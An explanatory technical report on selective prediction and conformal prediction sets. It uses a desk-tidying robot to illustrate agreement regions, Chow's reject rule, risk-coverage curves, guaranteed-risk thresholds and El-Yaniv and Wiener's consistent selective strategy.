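# Selective prediction and conformal prediction sets as rules for acting only where interpretations agree

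## Acting only where the possible answers agree

Selective prediction is a branch of machine learning that studies models that can either answer or abstain on each input, leaving the case to someone else when they abstain. In conformal prediction, a related technique, the model answers with a set of labels, and a calibration step makes that set contain the correct label at a rate chosen in advance, such as 90%. Both are mostly used for tasks like medical diagnosis, where the unknown is a label.

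The same idea could apply to a machine that follows instructions. A request such as "tidy the desk" can be read in several ways, and the choice of reading matters more for some objects on the desk than for others. A system could list the plausible readings, act where they all call for the same action, and abstain or ask everywhere else. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026), a decision rule for robots run by language models, defines an instruction as ambiguous if it has several admissible readings "that lead to different robot actions". "Put a bolt in tray 1" is ambiguous in a workshop that stocks three types of bolt. Differences between readings do no harm if they don't change what the robot does.

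Guessing what an ambiguous instruction means can go badly. *OntoPlan* (Nam, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested a planner for simulated household robots on ten ambiguous instructions, one of which was to tidy up the desk in the living room. The planner reached the intended goal on one instruction when a fixed automatic reply told it to make reasonable assumptions, and on eight when a person answered its questions. The eight included the desk, where the user wanted two mugs and two books put in a wall cabinet. Ten tasks are too few to estimate a rate, and the planner ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. *CLARA* (Bekris, Glytsos and colleagues, 2026), which reports work from early 2025, found a similar pattern. Six people rated pictures of finished household jobs on how well they matched what the person intended, and the average was 1.40 out of 5 without clarifying questions and 2.90 with them. Neither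 experiment tested doing the part on which all the meanings agree and asking only about the rest.

### Three readings and six objects

Suppose a robot can do one of three things with each object on a desk: bin it, put it away, or leave it. Its owner says "tidy the desk", which here has three possible goal interpretations. A goal interpretation is one possible meaning of an instruction or training signal, and it determines an answer in every situation. "Remove the rubbish" means binning the rubbish and leaving everything else. "Straighten up" means binning the rubbish and putting away whatever nobody is using. "Clear the surface" means putting away everything removable.

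| Object | Remove the rubbish | Straighten up | Clear the surface | In the agreement region? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple core | bin | bin | bin | **yes** |
| Crumpled receipt | bin | bin | bin | **yes** |
| Bolted-down lamp | leave | leave | leave | **yes** |
| Dirty mug | leave | put away | put away | no |
| Library book | leave | put away | put away | no |
| Open notebook | leave | leave | put away | no |

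The agreement region consists of the inputs on which every interpretation still considered possible gives the same answer. In this example, it contains the apple core, the receipt and the lamp. The robot can handle those three correctly without knowing which interpretation the owner has in mind, provided that the owner's actual meaning is among those considered.

Adding a fourth reading, "keep anything with writing on it", because the owner may need receipts for an expense claim, removes the receipt from the agreement region and leaves two objects. No additional reading could bring the mug in, because the existing readings would still disagree about it. Removing a reading can enlarge the region. If the owner mentions that the job is more than taking out the rubbish, "Remove the rubbish" is ruled out, and the region grows to five objects with the addition of the mug and the book. Removing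 "Straighten up" instead changes nothing, because the other two readings still differ on the same three objects. More generally, let *A*(*G*) be the agreement region of a set of interpretations *G*. If *G* ⊆ *G*′, then *A*(*G*′) ⊆ *A*(*G*), because whatever all members of the larger set agree on, all members of the smaller set agree on too.

A large agreement region is not in itself a good sign, because the list of readings may just be short. If the list has only one reading, the region is the whole desk. If the robot strikes "Remove the rubbish" from the list when the owner meant that, it will act on five objects and get two of them wrong.

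### The terms, applied to the desk

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, define a selective classifier as a pair (*f*, *g*), where *f* is an ordinary classifier and *g* equals 1 where the system answers and 0 where it abstains. They also allow *g* to be random. In the desk example, *f* could be "Straighten up" and *g* could equal 1 on the agreement region.

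Two numbers describe how such a pair performs. The acceptance rate is the share of inputs it answers, here 3/6. The selective risk is the error rate among the inputs it answers, or E[ℓ(*f*(*x*), *y*) | *g*(*x*) = 1], where *y* is the correct answer and ℓ is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. The selective risk is zero if the owner meant any one of the three readings. For the robot that wrongly ruled out "Remove the rubbish", the acceptance rate is 5/6 and the selective risk is 2/5. A robot that applied "Straighten up" to all six objects would have a lower error rate, 2/6, because it would correctly handle the notebook that the other robot skipped. Abstaining lowers the error rate only if the robot would have made errors at a higher rate on the inputs it skips than on those it answers.

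A risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against acceptance rate as the abstention rule becomes stricter or looser. Removing readings one at a time loosens the rule. The three cases above are points on this curve, with a selective risk of 0% when the rule accepts half the objects, 40% when it accepts five sixths, and 33% when it accepts all of them.

The version space is the set of all hypotheses in a chosen class that fit the training data. Suppose the class is the three readings and the training data is a single observation that the owner put a library book away last week. "Remove the rubbish" does not fit, so the version space contains the other two. If the robot had instead seen the owner bin an apple core, it would have learned nothing, because that fits all three readings. Only observations outside the current agreement region can narrow the version space.

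A prediction set is a set of labels that a system outputs instead of a single label. A simple way to build one here is to collect every action that at least one reading requires, which gives {bin} for the apple core and {leave, put away} for the notebook. A set with exactly one label is a singleton, and three items on the desk have singleton sets. Set coverage is the probability that the prediction set contains the true label. If the owner's meaning is one of the three readings, set coverage on this desk is 100%. A robot that acts only on singletons still has an acceptance rate of 50%.

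The literature uses "coverage" for both quantities. In selective classification, it means the share of inputs answered, which *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) also calls "participation". In conformal prediction, it means the chance that the set contains the truth. Rabanser's doctoral thesis, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), uses both senses in a single background chapter. The two quantities can differ widely. In *A Leakage-Proof Benchmark and Conformal Selective Triage for Electrohysterogram-Based Preterm Birth Prediction* (2026), the sets' coverage came close to its 90% target, but 72.7% of the sets contained both possible outcomes and 27.3% were singletons. Reading the 90% as the share of cases decided would overstate that share about threefold. From here on, this report uses "acceptance rate" for the share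 of inputs answered and "set coverage" for the chance that the set contains the truth. The risk-coverage curve keeps its established name, though the coverage in it is the acceptance rate.

*Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction* (Basu, 2026) limits the probability that a query is both answered and wrong. This probability can be confused with selective risk, which is the share of errors among answered inputs only, rather than among all inputs. For the robot that made two errors in five actions on six inputs, the probability is 2/6 and the selective risk is 2/5.

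### Three ways to decide when to act

The desk has so far acted only when every reading that fits agrees. Most selective classifiers instead use a threshold on one model's confidence. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (Pugnana, Perini and colleagues, 2024) describes how the designer picks a function that scores how likely the model is to be right, then sets a minimum score for answering. The most popular score is the largest of the probabilities the network assigns to the labels. Chow's rule, from 1957, is the ideal version for the case where the true probabilities are known. Conformal prediction uses held-out labelled examples, called a calibration set, to choose a cut-off. Every label that passes the cut-off stays in the prediction set, and the system acts if exactly one is left.

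These rules can select different objects. Suppose a trained model gives the scores below, the confidence rule requires a top score above 0.90, and calibration has put the cut-off for prediction sets at 0.25.

| Object | Bin | Put away | Leave | High confidence | All readings agree | One label survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple core | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.01 | act | act | act |
| Crumpled receipt | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | ask | act | ask |
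| Bolted-down lamp | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.85 | ask | act | act |
| Dirty mug | 0.02 | 0.93 | 0.05 | act | ask | act |
| Library book | 0.17 | 0.60 | 0.23 | ask | ask | act |
| Open notebook | 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.54 | ask | ask | ask |

Only the apple core passes all three tests. The model scores "put away" at 0.93 for the mug, even though under one live reading it should be left where it is. Its confidence falls below the threshold for the lamp, even though the readings don't conflict. *3D Instruction Ambiguity Detection* (Ding, Tang and colleagues, 2026) warns that a robot that judges ambiguity by its own confidence can be confident about an objectively ambiguous instruction and hesitate over a clear one.

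One model's score does not show what other, equally good models would answer. Many models can reach nearly the same accuracy but conflict on particular cases, which statisticians call predictive multiplicity (*Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, 2026). In medical diagnosis, *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) found that a patient's result could depend on the random seed used in training. An earlier rule from El-Yaniv and Wiener accepts exactly the inputs on which the whole version space agrees. They prove that no other rule with guaranteed zero error accepts more inputs, and they point out that thresholding a soft score does not produce this rule.

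A common compromise is to train several networks from different random starting points and measure how much they agree. These networks are only a sample of the hypotheses, so they agree on at least as many inputs as the full collection does, and usually on more (the shrinking property from the first table). Agreement among five networks is therefore some evidence, but not proof, that an input lies in the agreement region.

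The conformal rule differs from the confidence rule because it also depends on the runner-up's score. The receipt and the library book have the same top score, 0.60, but only the book yields a singleton, because the receipt's runner-up also passes the cut-off. With two labels this difference disappears, since the top score determines the runner-up's. *Class-Conditional Conformal Triage for ICAO Face-Image Compliance under Class Imbalance* (2026), a study of automated checks on identity photographs, notes that conformal methods become threshold rules in this case. It also found that raising the required set coverage first reduced abstentions, as empty sets disappeared, and then increased them, as second labels entered the sets. By contrast, adding a reading never enlarges an agreement region.

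A singleton set can still be wrong. If the owner meant "Remove the rubbish", the conformal rule acts on four objects and gets the mug and the book wrong. Set coverage on this desk is then 4/6, but a 90% guarantee can still hold because it is marginal, meaning that it applies on average over all inputs, not to each input or each kind of input. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, give the example of a 90% guarantee under which coverage is 92% for white patients and 62% for black patients. They also argue that acting on singletons to gain accuracy misuses the method, which does not control the error rate among singletons.

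### Changed inputs, changed answers, and goals

All of this assumes that the robot keeps working at desks like those it learned from. In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the correct answer to each input stays the same, as when the owner moves the robot to a workshop with more screws and fewer books. The correct answers can also change while the objects stay the same, as when a new flatmate wants mugs left out. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) calls this concept drift and considers it perhaps the hardest shift to adapt to, because it changes the relation between input and answer that a supervised model estimates. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that a change in the correct answers is ill-defined for inputs that never occurred in training, so the two shifts cannot be distinguished there. If the robot has never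 seen a soldering iron, for example, there is no earlier answer to compare with the new one.

How much the machine-learning tools can help a system that is unsure what someone wants depends on two questions. The first is whether the rule works for goals as well as for labels. A label usually comes from a fixed list, and an expert can supply the correct one for each calibration example. A robot has no complete list of what "tidy the desk" might mean, and only the owner knows the right answers. The second question is what happens when deployment differs from calibration. Derner states that the conformal guarantee does not survive a change of domain, and Mehrtens and colleagues measured set coverage below its target after shifts in the images and in the mix of diagnoses. In theory, the agreement rule should do better under covariate shift. If the owner's meaning is on the list, an object on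 which all readings agree gets the right treatment however rare it is, and the robot just asks more questions when the desk is unfamiliar. But a change in what the owner wants can put the correct reading outside the list.

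## Rejecting the inputs a classifier is least sure of

In the desk example, the confidence rule required a top score above 0.90, and nothing justified that figure. C. K. Chow, who worked on machines that read printed characters, showed in 1957 how to derive such a threshold from costs. Suppose a correct answer costs nothing, an error costs 1 and a rejection costs *c*. If the most likely label for an input *x* is correct with probability *p*(*x*), answering has an expected cost of 1 − *p*(*x*), while rejecting costs *c* whatever the label is. Answering is the cheaper choice when 1 − *p*(*x*) ≤ *c*, so the classifier should answer only when

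*p*(*x*) ≥ 1 − *c*.

Taking the cheaper option on every input also minimises the average cost over all inputs, so no other rule does better.

With *c* = 0.1, an error carries the same loss as ten questions, and the threshold is 0.9. If the dirty mug's top score of 0.93 is the true probability, acting on the mug has an expected loss of 0.07 and asking has a loss of 0.10, so the robot should act. For the lamp, at 0.85, acting would have an expected loss of 0.15, so the robot should ask. With three possible actions, the top probability cannot fall below 1/3, so the robot should never ask if the loss from a question is more than 2/3 of the loss from an error.

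In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), Chow added that the error rate follows from the rejection rate. The classifier misclassifies inputs right at the threshold with probability *c*. If lowering *c* slightly from 0.1 makes it reject another 1% of all inputs, it avoids errors on about 0.1% of all inputs. Adding up these changes from the strictest threshold gives the error rate at any other threshold, without labelled examples. Both Chow's rule and this calculation require correct probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are inaccurate, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

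### A risk-coverage curve by hand

The table ranks ten invented predictions by score. Accepting all predictions down to a given row gives one point on the risk-coverage curve. The last column shows the selective risk under a perfect ranking, which puts all seven correct predictions ahead of the three errors.

| Score | Correct? | Acceptance rate | Selective risk | Risk with perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
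| 0.99 | yes | 10% | 0/1 = 0% | 0% |
| 0.98 | yes | 20% | 0/2 = 0% | 0% |
| 0.96 | **no** | 30% | 1/3 = 33% | 0% |
| 0.93 | yes | 40% | 1/4 = 25% | 0% |
| 0.91 | yes | 50% | 1/5 = 20% | 0% |
| 0.84 | yes | 60% | 1/6 = 17% | 0% |
| 0.77 | yes | 70% | 1/7 = 14% | 0% |
| 0.70 | **no** | 80% | 2/8 = 25% | 13% |
| 0.62 | yes | 90% | 2/9 = 22% | 22% |
| 0.55 | **no** | 100% | 3/10 = 30% | 30% |

Chow's threshold of 0.9 accepts five predictions, one of them wrong. The total loss is 1.5 (1 for the error plus 0.5 for the five rejections), compared with 3 for answering everything. Accepting only the top two would have reduced the loss to 0.8. Chow's rule minimises expected loss, so another threshold can do better on a particular sample. Even if the scores are true probabilities, there is about a 21% chance of at least one error in the top five.

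A designer who cannot say how bad a rejection is compared with an error can set a target instead. One option is to limit selective risk and accept as many inputs as possible within that limit. With a limit of 20%, the best cut-off in the table accepts seven predictions. The other option is to set a minimum acceptance rate and make selective risk as low as possible. If the classifier must answer at least half the inputs, the best cut-off again accepts seven, because the risk is lower at 70% acceptance than at 50%. If the classifier ranked inputs by their true probability of error, expected selective risk would never fall as it accepted more inputs. When the measured risk does fall, either some errors have scores that are too high or the sample is too small to tell.

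Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, prove that Chow's cost model and both target-based problems lead to the same kind of strategy. The classifier picks the label with the lowest expected loss, answers if that loss is below a threshold, and rejects the input if it is above. When the loss equals the threshold, the classifier may need to decide randomly whether to answer, with a fixed probability of answering. In the table, for instance, accepting the eighth prediction half the time would give an expected 1.5 errors in 7.5 answers, exactly the 20% limit.

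Their analysis also implies that a score only has to put inputs in the right order to solve the two target-based problems. The scores can be far too high as probabilities, because the designer can move the threshold to compensate. Chow's threshold of 1 − *c* applies to the probability itself, so the size of the score matters there as well as the order.

### Selection with Guaranteed Risk

Ten predictions say little about the risk on future inputs. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, tackled the first target-based problem, a fixed limit on risk, for a network that has already been trained. Their algorithm, Selection with Guaranteed Risk, takes a target risk *r*\*, an allowed failure probability δ and a calibration set of *m* labelled examples. It works as follows:

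1. Compute a confidence score for every example and sort the examples by score. Most of their experiments use the largest probability that the network assigns to any label.
2. Take the score of the example in the middle of the current search range as a trial threshold, and accept every example that scores at least as high.
3. Count the accepted examples, *n*, and the errors among them, *e*. Then solve the equation below for *b*, where *k* is log₂ *m* rounded up, the number of rounds in the search.
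4. If *b* is below *r*\*, lower the threshold to accept more examples. Otherwise, raise it.
5. After *k* rounds, return the final threshold with its bound *b*.

The equation in step 3 is

Σ*ⱼ*₌₀*ᵉ* C(*n*, *j*) *bʲ* (1 − *b*)*ⁿ*⁻*ʲ* = δ/*k*.

The left side is the probability of seeing *e* or fewer errors in *n* answers if the true error rate is *b*. If the true rate were higher than *b*, a count this low would be even less likely. The bound from each round is therefore too low with probability at most δ/*k*, so the probability that any of the *k* bounds is too low is at most δ.

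Small samples give very weak bounds. For the ten predictions above, with δ = 0.05 and four rounds, two correct answers out of two give a bound of 89% on the selective risk, and one error in seven gives a bound of 63%. With 5,000 examples and δ = 0.001, certifying a risk of 1% takes at least 943 accepted examples with no errors.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the method on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and on the larger ImageNet collection. They set δ to 0.001 and measured the results on images that the algorithm had not used. The networks date from 2014 to 2016, so the acceptance rates are only of historical interest.

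| Images and network | Target risk | Acceptance rate | Selective risk on test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 1% | 78.6% | 0.92% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 2% | 21.3% | 1.87% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 10% | 59.5% | 9.38% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, one guess | 2% | 25.9% | 1.64% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, one guess | 10% | 65.0% | 9.88% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, five guesses | 2% | 59.4% | 1.89% |

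The published bounds appear tighter than the equation allows. For the 1% target on CIFAR-10, the algorithm accepted about 3,911 of 5,000 calibration images, with 31 errors. The reported bound is 0.99%, but solving the equation for those counts gives about 1.5%. The selective risk on test images stayed below the reported bound in every experiment, so the method worked in practice, but the claim of 99.9% certainty is harder to believe at these acceptance rates.

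The guarantee holds for any network and any score, although a poor score can leave the final bound far from the target. It requires the calibration examples and future inputs to be drawn independently from the same distribution. It is also marginal, so the risk on some rare kind of input can be much higher than the target.

### Why real classifiers fall short of a perfect ranking

How many inputs a classifier can accept at a given risk depends on how well its score separates correct answers from errors. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) compare real classifiers with the perfect ranking in the last column of the ten-row table. If a classifier is right on a share *a* of all inputs, a perfect ranking gives zero selective risk up to an acceptance rate of *a*, and a risk of 1 − *a*/*s* at any higher acceptance rate *s*. With *a* =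 0.7 and *s* = 0.8, the risk is 12.5%. Rabanser and Papernot call the shortfall from this ideal the selective-classification gap. In the table, the gap is 20 percentage points at 50% acceptance and zero at 90%.

They trace the gap to five sources. Some inputs have no certain answer, so even an ideal classifier gets some of them wrong. The network may be too simple to represent the best rule. The score may rank inputs in the wrong order. They measure this error as the average probability of a correct answer among the fraction *s* of inputs the classifier is most likely to get right, minus that average among the inputs it accepts. A finite sample makes the threshold and the measured risk imprecise by an amount proportional to 1/√*n*. The fifth source combines imperfect training with changes between training and deployment.

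Rabanser and Papernot present a theorem that the gap is at most the sum of these terms. The list of terms works better as a guide to what might be wrong than as a numerical budget. Their formula for the second source, the limits of the network, compares the probability that the classifier is right with the probability that the label is 1. When an ideal classifier correctly answers 0 on an input with no noise, these probabilities differ by 1, the largest possible value.

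The experiments support the first two entries on the list. More label noise and simpler networks both widened the gap. A small extension to language models used two sizes of Google's Gemma 3 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. The gap, measured as the area between the real curve and the ideal one, was 0.107 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.082 for the 12-billion-parameter model. For the smaller model, it was 0.018 on the easiest quarter of the questions and 0.316 on the noisiest.

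#### Calibration and ranking

Many engineers try to improve a confidence score by calibrating it, so that answers with a score of 0.9, for example, are right 90% of the time. A correction that keeps the scores in the same order cannot change the risk-coverage curve. Squaring every score in the ten-row table turns 0.99 into 0.98 and 0.55 into 0.30, but the error in third place stays there, and the classifier accepts the same predictions at every acceptance rate.

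Temperature scaling, the most common correction, divides the network's raw outputs by a number *T* before converting them into probabilities. This always preserves the ranking of inputs by top probability when there are two labels, but can occasionally swap two inputs when there are three or more. Rabanser and Papernot give an example with raw outputs of (−2, −3, −3) for one input and (0, −0.1, −3) for another. At *T* = 1 the top probabilities are 0.576 and 0.512, so the first input ranks higher, but at *T* = 3 they are 0.411 and 0.428, so the second does. Such swaps happen only when the outputs are closely matched, so they have little effect on the curve as a whole.

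Each cell of the CIFAR-100 results in Rabanser's thesis lists the area of the gap, followed by the calibration error, which is the average difference between stated confidence and actual accuracy. Lower is better for both.

| Method | Small network | ResNet-18 | WideResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 0.086 / 0.142 | 0.033 / 0.052 | 0.031 / 0.066 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.085 / 0.008 | 0.033 / 0.045 | 0.032 / 0.050 |
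| Self-adaptive training | 0.081 / 0.116 | 0.028 / 0.034 | 0.028 / 0.046 |
| Five networks averaged | 0.065 / 0.019 | 0.026 / 0.026 | 0.026 / 0.030 |

In the small network, temperature scaling removed almost all of the calibration error but barely reduced the gap. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced both. Self-adaptive training, which adjusts the labels of uncertain examples during training, also reduced both, though by less in the small network. These two methods change how the inputs rank by confidence. Rabanser and Papernot also trained a second network to predict the first one's errors from its internal features. On CIFAR-100, its predictions contained useful information that was missing from the plain and temperature-scaled scores, but they offered little improvement over the other two methods.

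These results come from a few image collections, so averaging may not be the best choice on other data. Pugnana and colleagues compared 18 methods on 44 datasets and found no clear winner. Most of the differences were not statistically significant.

#### The gap under shift

Rabanser and Papernot then changed the inputs after training. Their simplest test used "two moons", an artificial dataset of points in two interlocking crescents, with one label per crescent. They sheared the test points, rotated them by 30 degrees, or moved them all in one direction. They also used CIFAR-10C, which adds 15 kinds of noise, blur, weather effects and digital damage to the CIFAR-10 photographs at five levels of severity. Another test used Camelyon17, a cancer-detection dataset in which the test images come from a different hospital system than the training images.

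The gap widened in all three tests, and more severe changes widened it further. On CIFAR-10C, its area rose from 0.004 for clean images to 0.106 at the highest severity, according to Rabanser's thesis. The perfect-ranking curve starts from the classifier's accuracy on the same images, so it already accounts for the accuracy lost on damaged images. The wider gap therefore means that the score also became worse at identifying errors, so rejecting low-scoring inputs helped less when errors were more common.

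The study describes all of these changes as covariate shift. That is doubtful for the two moons dataset, because moving the points can put part of one crescent where the other used to be. The same coordinates then have a different correct label, and no confidence score computed from the coordinates could reveal the change.

### Stated confidence in language-model agents

Language models can also state their confidence in words or numbers. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) tested whether such statements predict failure on tasks that take several steps. At every step, the model estimated its chance of eventually succeeding. In one task, HotpotQA, the model looks up facts to answer a question, usually in about three steps. In the other, ALFWorld, it has up to 50 steps to finish a job in a simulated household.

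The table shows the chance that a randomly chosen step from a successful run has a higher estimate than one from a failed run, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For comparison, the last column uses only the number of steps taken so far.

| Task and model | Stated confidence | Number of steps |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.591 | 0.562 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.533 | 0.755 |
| ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.293 | 0.768 |

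On HotpotQA, the difference was too small to be statistically reliable. On ALFWorld, counting steps worked far better than asking the model, because failing runs tend to last longer. Llama's estimates were worse than guessing, so a rule that continued only its confident runs would have favoured failing runs. When the models made their first mistake on ALFWorld, their average stated confidence in that action was about 0.85.

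Lin and colleagues also ran Gemini 3.1 Pro, a frontier model, on the same HotpotQA questions in August 2026. It succeeded 72% of the time, compared with 66% for Qwen, but its calibration error was twice Qwen's, and it was overconfident at every step. Its estimates ranked successes above failures better than the step count did, but the step count was uninformative in such short runs. They did not test a frontier model on the longer household tasks.

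Recalibration did not fix the ranking here either. After a correction fitted to past outcomes, Llama's calibration error on ALFWorld fell from 0.650 to under 0.001, but its ranking score only reached 0.498. The correction had replaced nearly every estimate with about 11%, the share of steps that came from successful runs. These estimates are almost perfectly calibrated, but they are useless for deciding when to stop because they are nearly all the same. A threshold on an agent's stated confidence therefore needs to be checked on the task at hand, even when calibration is good.

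### Two confident models that disagree

Equally good models can disagree on particular inputs, even if they rank familiar inputs well. Suppose a robot learns from small, crumpled objects, which its owner bins, and large, smooth ones, which its owner puts away. One model uses only texture and gives "bin" a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻⁵*ᵘ*), where *u* is 1 for crumpled objects and −1 for smooth ones. A second model uses the same formula but only considers size, with *u* equal to 1 for small objects and −1 for large ones. Both models give the correct action a probability of 0.993 on every training example.

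Then the robot finds a large, crumpled scarf. The first model assigns a probability of 0.993 to "bin", and the second assigns the same probability to "put away". Under Chow's rule with *c* = 0.1, the robot acts whichever model it has, although the scarf is outside the region where the two models agree.

No amount of calibration on the familiar objects would expose the problem, because the two models give identical scores on them. They therefore have the same calibration error and risk-coverage curve, and Selection with Guaranteed Risk returns the same threshold and bound for both. The bound is valid as long as the robot meets only small crumpled things and large smooth things, so it does not apply to scarves.

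Averaging the two models would give each action a probability of 0.5, and the robot would ask. But five networks trained from different starting points might all learn to rely on texture, and then their average would be as confident as any one of them. To be sure that all the rules consistent with the training data give the same answer, the robot would have to consider every rule in the version space, as El-Yaniv and Wiener's agreement rule does.

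## Predicting only where every fitting hypothesis agrees

A robot using El-Yaniv and Wiener's agreement rule would ask about the scarf, because the texture model and the size model disagree about it. The rule, which they call the consistent selective strategy, starts with a class *F* of hypotheses and *m* labelled training examples. It uses any one hypothesis from the version space to answer inside the agreement region (their "maximal agreement set") and abstains everywhere else.

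### Why the rule never errs

Suppose the correct labels come from some hypothesis *f*\* in *F*, without noise. Then *f*\* labels every training example correctly, so it belongs to the version space. The strategy outputs a label only where all members of the version space agree, so its label matches that of *f*\* and is correct.

This argument involves no probabilities. It holds for any training set, however small or unrepresentative, and for new inputs from any source, whereas Selection with Guaranteed Risk requires future inputs to resemble the calibration set. But the argument does require *f*\* to be in *F*. If the owner sorts by colour, the texture rule and the size rule can both be wrong when they agree that a small, crumpled red handkerchief belongs in the bin.

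Abstaining on everything would also avoid errors, so the acceptance rate matters too. No error-free rule can answer more often than the agreement rule (El-Yaniv and Wiener's Theorem 7). Suppose another rule, trained on the same data, answers some input *x*₀ outside the agreement region. Hypotheses in the version space disagree about *x*₀, so this answer contradicts at least one of them, say *h*. Suppose also that *h* is the truth, that *x*₀ occurs with a small probability ε, and that all other inputs are the ones in the training set. There is some chance of drawing the same training set under these conditions. The rule would then give the same wrong answer on *x*₀ and err with probability ε, so its error is not zero for every possible truth and every distribution of inputs.

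The theorem covers only rules that must be right whichever hypothesis in *F* is true. A rule that is allowed a small risk of error can answer more often.

### How often it can answer

For a finite class, Theorem 8 gives a minimum acceptance rate. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training examples, the strategy accepts at least

1 − (|*F*| ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / *m*

of new inputs from the same distribution. With 20 hypotheses, 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the two terms in the bracket are 13.86 and 3.00, so the acceptance rate is at least 98.3%.

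The proof considers every set of hypotheses whose members do not all agree on at least a share ε of inputs. All members of such a set can fit the *m* training examples only if every example falls where they agree, because any other example would rule out at least one of them. The probability of this is at most (1 − ε)*ᵐ*. There are at most 2^|*F*| such sets, so the probability that this happens for any of them is at most 2^|*F*| (1 − ε)*ᵐ*. For 20 hypotheses and ε = 1.7%, the bound is roughly 4%, from about a million sets with a chance of about 4 in 100 million each.

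This bound depends on the number of hypotheses itself, while the usual bound for a learner that always answers depends only on the logarithm of that number. With a million hypotheses and 1,000 examples, a learner that always answers has an error rate of at most 1.7%, with 95% confidence. With the same million hypotheses, the agreement rule would need more than 693,000 examples before Theorem 8 guaranteed that it answered anything.

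Some classes are this demanding. Suppose exactly one of *n* objects is dangerous, and each hypothesis labels a different object as the dangerous one. Each safe object in the training data rules out one hypothesis. Until the dangerous object appears in the training data, the strategy has to abstain on every object it has not yet seen, because one surviving hypothesis labels that object dangerous and the others label it safe. El-Yaniv and Wiener use this class to show that their bound is the best possible up to a constant factor.

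Other classes are much easier than their size suggests. *Answer or Abstain* (Jiang, 2026) relates the abstention rate to the star number, *s*. This is the largest number of inputs such that, for some hypothesis and each of those inputs, another hypothesis in the class gives a different answer on that input and the same answers on the others. After *n* random examples, the best error-free rule abstains on at most *s*/(*n* + 1) of inputs on average, and for some distribution it must abstain at a rate within a constant factor of that bound.

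The rules "bin anything lighter than *w* grams", one for every possible *w*, form an infinite class, so Theorem 8 gives no guarantee when there are also infinitely many possible weights. But only the two objects nearest the cut-off, one on each side, can change their label without forcing another object's label to change. The star number is therefore 2, and after 1,000 examples the robot abstains on at most 0.2% of objects on average. It asks only about objects with weights between those of the heaviest object it has seen binned and the lightest it has seen kept.

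### Two arcs on which linear classifiers must reject everything

A linear classifier in the plane gives one label to the points on one side of a line and the other label to the rest. This class is simple by the usual measure. Its VC dimension, the largest number of points that lines can split in every possible way, is 3. El-Yaniv and Wiener prove in Theorem 14 that the agreement rule can still fail completely for this class.

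They place all inputs on two arcs that bulge towards each other, like the brackets in ")(":

(*x* − 2)² + *y*² = 2 with *x* < 1, and (*x* + 2)² + *y*² = 2 with *x* > −1.

Inputs fall uniformly at random along both arcs, and the true classifier is a line through the gap, such as *x* = 0. For any point on the right-hand arc that is not in the training set, the tangent at that point separates the rest of that arc from the whole left-hand arc. Moving the tangent very slightly to the right puts the point on the same side as the left-hand arc and leaves every training example correctly labelled. The new line and the line *x* = 0 both fit the data, but they disagree about this point.

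The same construction works for every point on either arc, so the agreement region contains only the training points. A new random input has zero probability of landing on one of them, so the acceptance rate is zero for any finite number of examples. On the same problem, a learner that always answers would have an error rate of at most about 5% after 1,000 examples, with 95% confidence.

The difficulty comes from requiring zero error. Jiang also studied the case in which a wrong answer is penalized *K* times as much as an abstention. For lines in the plane, the achievable average penalty then falls in proportion to 1/*n*, as in ordinary learning. With many examples, the option to abstain reduces this penalty by only a constant factor for lines, but by a factor of about *K* for weight cut-offs. For all classes with two labels, abstaining does not help when *K* is 2 or less, which agrees with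 Chow's rule.

The arcs are a worst case. When the inputs come from a fixed number of bell-shaped (Gaussian) clouds, El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that the acceptance rate of linear classifiers approaches 100% as the training set grows. This happens because only the few examples on the outer edges of the clouds restrict where the line can go. But the guarantee is of little use at practical training set sizes. With *d* features, the bound on the rejection rate contains the term (log *m*)^(*d*²)/*m*. For ten features, ignoring constants and using natural logarithms, this term stays above 1 until *m* reaches about 10²⁸¹. The strategy may do far better in practice than this bound guarantees.

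### Checking agreement with two separability tests

There are infinitely many lines, so a program cannot check them one by one. El-Yaniv and Wiener avoid this by waiting until a new input *x* arrives:

1. Add *x* to the training set with the label "positive", and test whether a linear classifier can fit the enlarged set.
2. Do the same with the label "negative".
3. If both sets can be fitted, abstain. If only one can, answer with that label.

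If both sets can be fitted, two classifiers in the version space disagree about *x*. If only one can, every classifier in the version space gives *x* the label it has in that set. If neither can, no linear classifier fits the training data, so the assumption behind the guarantee is false.

Suppose the robot scores objects by how crumpled and how small they are, with 0 as the average. It has seen a receipt at (1, 1) go into the bin and a jumper at (−1, −1) go into a drawer. For a scarf at (1, −1), a line can separate the bin objects from the drawer objects whichever label the scarf gets, so the robot asks. It bins a sweet wrapper at (2, 2) without asking, because if the wrapper belonged in the drawer, the receipt would lie on a straight line between two drawer objects, and no linear classifier could fit that.

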